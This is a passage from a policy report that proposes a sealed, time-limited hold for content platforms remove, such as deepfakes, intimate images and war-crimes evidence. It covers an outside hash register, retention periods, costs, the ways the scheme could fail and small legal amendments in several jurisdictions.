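The European Union's terrorist-content Regulation shows how a law can make a company keep such a store. Failing to preserve removed material is itself punishable, and member states must report each year how many times their authorities asked for that material. The company may still want to lose evidence of its own mistakes, and the law cannot change that.

A court has less reason to do that. Costello (2018) argued in *Crucial video evidence of war crimes is being deleted* for a website run by the International Criminal Court where witnesses could upload files. Peake reports in *Challenges of Using Digital Evidence for War Crimes Prosecutions* that the court launched one, OTPLink, in May 2023. But OTPLink can store only what people submit, and most victims of a deepfake have no copy of the original file.

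Costello also points out that no one sets up a body to collect evidence until a conflict reaches a certain level, and that material disappears in the meantime. White (2023), in *Closing cases with open-source*, proposes a permanent investigative body with common standards. White reports that some groups cannot afford to store anything, while some investigators re-upload files to their own YouTube or Vimeo accounts, where a moderator could remove them again.

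A national regulator could receive copies from every platform automatically, which would prevent missing submissions. But the same state could then order a post removed and hold the only copy. DW reports that Indian authorities can order the removal of content that is illegal under any law, including laws on national security and public order.

Secure rooms, which the EU's rules for vetted researchers allow, deal only with access. Somebody else must still have kept the posts.

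| Arrangement | Speed of removal | Completeness | Access | Privacy | Cost | Resistance to political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent repository | No delay if copying is automatic | Only what companies send | Wide, by application | A second copy of everything | High, with no settled funder | Good, in the right country |
| Separate digital lockers | Same | Varies with the holder | Different for each purpose | Better, because few people see sensitive items | Higher than one archive | Varies with the holder |
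| Platform store under a legal duty | No delay | Best | Narrow | No extra holder, but staff may misuse it | Falls on the company | Weak against local orders |
| Court store | No effect | Poor, because people must submit files | Investigators and parties | Strict rules, but another copy | Public money | Depends on the court's independence |
| Regulator's store | No delay if copying is automatic | Good | Set by statute | One large official archive | Public money | Weakest |
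| Secure room | No effect | Same as the store behind it | Approved researchers | Strong, because files stay inside | Staff and equipment for each project | Depends on who approves users |

### Why none of these became standard

Rights groups have pressed companies about removed content since at least 2017. Kyiv Post reports that the companies resist, probably because they don't want outsiders to see their methods. A YouTube spokesman said that people who document abuses "should observe best practices for securing and preserving their content".

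That advice works for someone who has the original, but Dana never had the file that somebody made of her. Ihor Zakharenko, who films attacks on civilians in Ukraine, gave the BBC four clips, which it uploaded to Instagram and YouTube through dummy accounts as a test. The platforms removed all four within ten minutes, three of them within one minute, but Zakharenko still had his files.

Some companies have been receptive. According to Al Majalla's article, firms had discussed contributing to an independent archive or keeping the material themselves, and Twitter told Human Rights Watch that it supported work on ways to widen access. Koenig saw several obstacles: companies have no legal duty to collect evidence, and an archive raises problems of copyright, national security and the privacy of everyone shown. No one has agreed to pay for an archive either. Koenig suggested a permanent endowment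 from the companies and some large governments.

The simplest explanation is probably that companies have no legal duty to keep what they remove. A company that kept it would bear the cost and the risk of a leak, while nearly all the benefit would go to other people. Where platforms do routinely keep removed content for outsiders to use, a law requires it, as with terrorist material in Europe and child abuse reports in America.

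### A sealed hold at the platform, with an outside register

The design below is this report's own combination of parts from the laws and proposals above. No legislature or company has adopted it as a whole.

When a platform removes a reported item, a single action hides it from the public and copies it into a sealed hold. The hold contains the file as uploaded, the account number and login records, the views and shares so far, the report, and the decision to remove the item. This has to happen automatically, before the poster can close the account.

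The platform encrypts each item with its own key and splits that key with an independent body. That body also runs a register, which lists each item's cryptographic hash, a general description such as "synthetic nudity, adult", the platform, the removal date and the expiry date. The register contains no pictures or names. The person who reported the item gets its entry number.

A lawyer or researcher could use the register to find out that evidence exists, and the hash would help show that nobody has changed the file. The register would omit perceptual hashes, because researchers disagree about whether an attacker can rebuild a rough picture from them.

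A register of evidence should not double as a blocking list, and it should mark each decision that someone has disputed or reversed. A database shared by Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter, YouTube and others shows the risks. By July 2020 it contained more than 300,000 hashes of "terrorist" content, and outsiders had little idea what the items were. Human Rights Watch thought that small companies would probably remove anything that matched, because they lacked the staff to review it.

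If the platform finds a mark showing which AI tool made the picture, it sends the tool's developer the picture's hashes and a notice to keep any matching generation record.

After 12 months the two bodies destroy their parts of the key, which makes every copy of the item unreadable. A victim, court, regulator or approved researcher can extend the hold for named items and a stated period. An extension does not include permission to open an item, which requires a separate decision. The register records who opened it and why.

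### Different rules for different content

| Type of content | How long the platform keeps it | Who can extend the hold | Who can open it | Research use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | The period set by statute | Only those the statute names | Police and authorised bodies | No access to images; counts only |
| Intimate images of adults | 12 months, or less if the victim asks | Victim or court | Victim's lawyer, police or an accused person's lawyer, if a court agrees | Small samples in a secure room, without the pictures of anyone who objects |
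| Political deepfakes and fraud | 12 months | Person shown or defrauded, court, regulator or approved researcher | The same people, for an approved purpose | Full samples in a secure room |
| Removals under appeal | Until the appeal ends | Poster or complaints body | Reviewers and auditors | Samples for measuring errors |

Child abuse material stays in its existing legal channel because keeping a second archive of it would usually be a crime, even with good intentions. If a moderator discovers that someone in a preserved picture who was thought to be an adult is 16, the picture must move to that channel at once.

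A victim who reports an intimate image would choose between a hold and erasure. Erasure would take effect after 30 days, which gives the police time to object in court and gives a victim whose partner pressured her into it time to change her mind. It would destroy the picture but keep the hash and login records for the rest of the 12 months, filed under the register number instead of her name. Those records would often be enough to identify the poster or clear an innocent suspect, but nobody could check again what the picture showed.

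The public has a stronger interest in knowing what political deepfakes and fraud circulated, and letting a researcher see them usually does less harm. A cloned voice that asks pensioners for money embarrasses the person imitated, but studying the recording doesn't repeat the injury the way viewing a fake nude can. Researchers could receive hundreds of these items at a time.

Nobody knows at the time of removal which removals are mistakes, so an item starts under the rules for what it appears to be and changes category when somebody appeals. Appeals are common. In the first three months of 2020, Facebook users appealed 479,700 removals for graphic violence and got 119,500 of the items back, about one in four. Facebook also restored 199,200 items of supposed "terrorist propaganda" without any appeal, which was possible only because it had kept them.

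Reversible removal can also be faster, because a platform that can restore a post can hide a reported nude first and check the claim afterwards. But people may file false reports to silence somebody. Shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Twitter suspended several accounts that were reporting on Russian troop movements. The owners blamed a mass-reporting campaign by bots. Twitter said it found no sign of one, but admitted the error and reinstated many of the accounts. A moderator should therefore review political content before hiding it, even if that delays removal by an hour.

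### Why 12 months

The hold has to last long enough for the slowest legitimate user to obtain the evidence. A disputed request by EU researchers can take about 233 days. If a team needs 90 days to notice the harm and prepare its application, the total is about 323 days, so a 12-month hold leaves about 42 days to spare.

There is a precedent for that length. The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (REPORT Act, 2024) already requires large American platforms to keep the material they report as suspected child sexual exploitation in secure storage for 12 months.

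The 90 days is the weak part of the calculation because it is a guess. A team that needed five months to prepare would miss the deadline by about 18 days if the platform fought at every stage. Setting the period at two years would fix this, but it would mean holding everybody's pictures twice as long for the sake of a few slow applications.

It would be better to let the regulator freeze the requested items on the day an application arrives. A 180-day hold would then be long enough, with three months to spare. Compared with a 12-month hold, it would halve both the size of the archive and the time a given picture is exposed to theft. The regulator would need to screen out frivolous applications quickly, because otherwise anyone could keep strangers' pictures in storage by applying. Until the law provides for a freeze, a 12-month hold is safer.

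This reasoning is much weaker for intimate images, since few researchers would see them anyway. Keeping Dana's picture is justified because she might bring a claim or someone else might need it for a defence. That is why she can end the hold early but a fraudster cannot.

### What it would cost

Suppose a large platform removes a million items a month and the average file is 10 megabytes. That adds 10 terabytes a month, so a one-year hold levels off at 120 terabytes. At 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, roughly what large cloud companies have long charged for standard storage, this would cost $2,760 a month, or about $33,000 a year. A second copy stored elsewhere would double the cost. If most items were long videos and the average file was 100 megabytes, one copy would cost about $330,000 a year, which a company of that size could still easily afford.

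Reviewing requests would cost far more than storing the material. If 1% of the items drew a request, trained reviewers would have to handle 120,000 cases a year. At half an hour per case and $40 an hour, this would cost $2.4 million, more than 70 times the cost of storing one copy of every item. These inputs are only illustrative, but review would still cost more than storage with a tenth as many requests.

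Security also requires specialists, outside audits and a log that someone reads. Reviewers who look at abuse all day need support too. NCMEC set up a support programme in 1999, and Human Rights Watch considers a similar one essential for any archive of distressing material.

The platform should pay for storage, as a cost of running the service. Police and research institutions could pay towards review, but victims should pay nothing. Charging police would not be new, since Google announced in January 2020 that it would charge American police for responding to warrants and subpoenas.

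### One deepfake from report to expiry

Suppose Dana's case happens in 2027, under this design, and that the picture carries a mark from a commercial image tool.

| Date | What happens under the design | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Dana reports the post at 9:00 and chooses a hold. By 9:05 the platform has hidden the post, sealed the records and sent her a register number | The picture stays up for another day or more |
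| 2 February | The poster closes the account and deletes the conversation with the image tool | The login records may soon expire |
| 3 February | A moderator confirms the removal. The platform notifies the tool's developer, which keeps the matching record | The developer erases the conversation by 4 March |
| 3 March | Dana has a lawyer, who suspects Mark | The lawyer has a screenshot |
| 15 March | A court orders both companies to disclose their records | The companies may have nothing to disclose |
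| 29 March | The records lead the police to a colleague of Dana's, not to Mark | Mark remains the only suspect |
| 10 January 2028 | The trial is unfinished, so the court extends the hold past 1 February | There is no file to keep |
| 30 June 2028 | The time for an appeal ends. The platform and the register destroy their parts of the key | The colleague may still have the picture |

If Dana had chosen erasure on the first day, the platform would have destroyed the picture on 3 March, just as she found a lawyer. The login records and the developer's record would have survived, so the police could still have found the colleague, but it would have been harder to prove in court exactly what he had posted.

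If she had done nothing after her report, the hold would have ended on 1 February 2028. The register would keep the hash and the date of destruction, so she could check that the platform had destroyed the material.

The case goes well partly because of its assumptions. If the poster had used a borrowed phone and run the model on his own computer, no developer would have a record of his use, and the login addresses might not identify him. The material kept under the hold would still prove what he published and when.

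### How it could fail

The most likely failure is that the hold collects too much. A company that fears a fine for missing evidence may seal every removed post, including millions of pieces of spam. The duty should therefore cover only listed categories, start with a report or a removal, and never require a company to scan private messages. Koenig suggested limiting a war-crimes archive by date and place. Similarly, a hold on political deepfakes could begin and end with the election campaign.

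Governments may later ask for more categories or for routine access. Publishing the number of official requests each year, as European states already report it to the Commission, would at least show any increase. For political content, a body in another country could hold the second part of the key, so that no single government could force both holders to open an item.

A thief who broke into the platform's store would get encrypted files but only half of each key. Each item has its own key, so stealing one complete key would expose only one picture. The REPORT Act sets a sensible minimum for contractors that handle material for NCMEC. They must minimize the number of staff with access, use end-to-end encryption or an equivalent, pass an independent security audit every year and promptly fix any problems found.

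Some platforms will delete the material anyway, and ordinary laws against destroying evidence may not apply to them. Costello found that the Irish offence did not cover evidence of international crimes, and that deletion by an algorithm would probably not meet its standard for corporate guilt. The register makes such deletions easier to detect. Each year an auditor could pick 200 entries at random and run software that recalculates the hash from each stored file without displaying the file. If the company had lost only 2% of its files, the auditor would have a 98% chance of finding at least one missing.

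A company could get around that check by never registering an item. But a victim who reports a post and receives no register number would know something is wrong and could tell the regulator.

Human Rights Watch warned that a one-hour removal deadline could force some small services to close, and a forum run by one volunteer cannot also maintain a secure archive. It could instead encrypt each removed item, send it to a shared custodian, and then delete its own copy. The encryption has to come first because, as White warns, investigators can lose control over access to unencrypted evidence stored with a third party. The same arrangement would suit nudify companies, which nobody should trust with the archive, though the worst of them will ignore any such duty until police intervene.

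National laws will also conflict. A post that is criminal in one country may be ordinary politics in another, and the server may be in a third. The EU's terrorist-content regulation offers a partial answer. When one member state orders a company based in another to remove a post, the authority in the company's home country can examine the order within 72 hours. If it finds a serious or manifest breach of the regulation or of fundamental rights, the company must immediately restore the post, unless the post broke the company's own rules. A similar check on sealed holds would let a foreign government have a post hidden locally without gaining a right to the poster's records. It would not protect a company's employees in a country that threatened to arrest them.

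### The smallest changes in the law

The United States could do most of this by adding two sentences to the TAKE IT DOWN Act. One would say that hiding an image from everyone and sealing the copy counts as removing it. The other would require the platform to keep that copy for 12 months unless the person shown asks for erasure. Congress has made this kind of change before, when it lengthened the child abuse retention period by replacing "90 days" with "1 year".

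In the EU, lawmakers could copy the preservation article of the terrorist-content Regulation into the DSA, extend it to reported deepfakes, and add approved research and victims' legal claims to the permitted uses. A legal duty would give companies a firmer basis under the GDPR for keeping the files. A further clause would let a Digital Services Coordinator have items preserved when a researcher applies. The Commission could consider these changes in its evaluation of the terrorist-content Regulation, which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) notes was due in 2026 and should cover privacy and how well the safeguards work. The number of official access requests could show whether anyone uses the material companies have kept.

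Britain could add a retention period for removed material to its new 48-hour takedown limit. India already has a 180-day retention period, and it needs rules on access more than a longer period. Those rules would give victims and posters a right to ask for the material and require officials to get a judge's approval before seeing it.

AI developers would need a separate duty to keep any record of generating a picture once a platform or victim notifies them about it. The duty would apply to one picture at a time, so developers would not have to store everyone's conversations in case one became relevant.

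If a legislature passes only one of these changes, it should require platforms to seal what they remove. Lawmakers can add a register or widen access later, but they cannot recover files that platforms have erased.
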